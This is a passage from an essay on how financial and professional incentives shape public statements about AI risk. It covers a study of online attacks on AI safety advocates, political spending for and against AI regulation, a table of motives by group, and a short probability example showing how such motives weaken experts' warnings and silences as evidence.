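Coxon's resignation was followed by many attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out where they came from. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or connected AI safety with the "woke left". Others criticised METR, the nonprofit that assesses Anthropic, or argued that existing liability laws could replace regulation. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

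Johnston concluded that much of this came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, three groups that oppose regulation (Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future), and the *All-In* podcast. But he also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger. A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

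Johnston founded a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, so he belongs to the movement under attack. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote AI safety too. More seriously, he chose the accounts because they were attacking safety advocates, so his results can't show why most people who doubt AI risk doubt it. A search for the busiest accounts will also tend to find people who post for a living. If fifty accounts had written all 10,000 posts, they would have averaged 200 each. Some of the posts may not have denied the danger, since a person can fear AI and still prefer lawsuits to regulation.

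A sudden rise in similar posts also doesn't prove that anyone organised it, because everybody was reacting to the same news. Constantin writes that *The Next Web*'s own reporting found people imitating one another, not coordinating, and much of the backlash may have spread this way. Ng, for his part, considers the warnings about AI risk a publicity campaign. A fair test would run Johnston's searches on posts that defend AI safety, and it would surely find many accounts tied to the movement's funders.

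The industry's election spending is easier to trace. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, according to Hashim and Irwin. It used $8.2 million of this to oppose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but the winner also wanted "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

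By then the group was struggling. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and Conway regretted giving anything, according to a man who works for him. The other side was also spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety, and a new group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. These sums affect what voters hear and whom they elect, but they poorly explain what researchers on either side write in anonymous surveys.

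Critics of AI safety say that it is the side running a funded campaign. In October 2025 David Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some AI safety advocates were acting in their own interest or for billionaires behind the scenes. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), safety groups call this an attempt to intimidate them. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026) compares the field to the experts who used to monitor disinformation on social media, and says that some of them have moved into AI safety. It also objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government.

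An opinion about immigration has no bearing on whether METR's tests are any good. Federal money would also be an odd explanation for alarm at RAND in 2026, when the president was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. If anything, it gave RAND a reason to sound calm. But the article is right that outside evaluators stand to gain from their own proposals. A law requiring frontier companies to admit evaluators would give METR more work and influence, and anyone who relies on METR's judgement that such a law is necessary should take that into account.

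### When incentives pull in opposite directions

Some motives encourage alarm and others encourage calm. Their strength differs from group to group, so we can't take what people say at face value by assuming that the motives cancel out.

| Group | Reasons to sound alarmed | Reasons to sound calm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of frontier companies | Protective rules, and products that seem powerful | Fear of regulation, and nervous customers |
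| Staff of frontier companies | Respect from worried senior colleagues | Stock, loyalty and discomfort about their own work |
| Former staff | Attention, and support from the safety community | Remaining shares, old contracts and future jobs |
| Chip makers and open-model companies | Few, unless they sell safety as a feature | Lost sales, and rules they might be unable to follow |
| Academics with few commercial ties | Attention and safety grants | Scorn from some colleagues |

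Nearly all of Nvidia's interests favour calm about AI risk, so Huang's lack of worry is very weak evidence about the risk itself. It would be remarkable if he announced that AI might kill everyone. The heads of frontier companies have large interests in both warning and reassuring the public, so it is hard to know how much to discount either kind of statement.

Even if the motives for speaking and for staying silent were equally strong, they would still make what people say weaker evidence. Suppose an expert has a 0.25 chance of having a motive that makes him speak whatever he thinks, and a 0.25 chance of having one that keeps him silent. Otherwise he follows his judgement, and speaks with probability 0.6 if the arguments for concern are good and 0.2 if they are bad. He then speaks with probability 0.25 + (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.55, if the arguments are good, and 0.25 + (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.35, if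 they are bad.

The two motives together therefore make both his warning and his silence less informative. His warning favours the arguments by about 1.6 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for an expert with neither motive. His silence counts against them by 0.65 to 0.45, or about 1.4 to 1, instead of 2 to 1.

Academics with few commercial ties are the most informative group, because they have less money at stake in either direction. A university post alone doesn't put someone in this group. Ng is an adjunct professor at Stanford, but his investments matter more here than his title. Survey designers could ask researchers whether they own shares in AI companies, consult for them or take their grants, and then compare the views on AI risk of those who do and those who don't.

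The people with the fewest conflicts of interest also tend to know the least about unreleased models. In October 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a friend at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months and cited "information on the inside". Patel thought that if the company's staff really believed this, they should publish their evidence, which would let people with no stake in Anthropic judge it.
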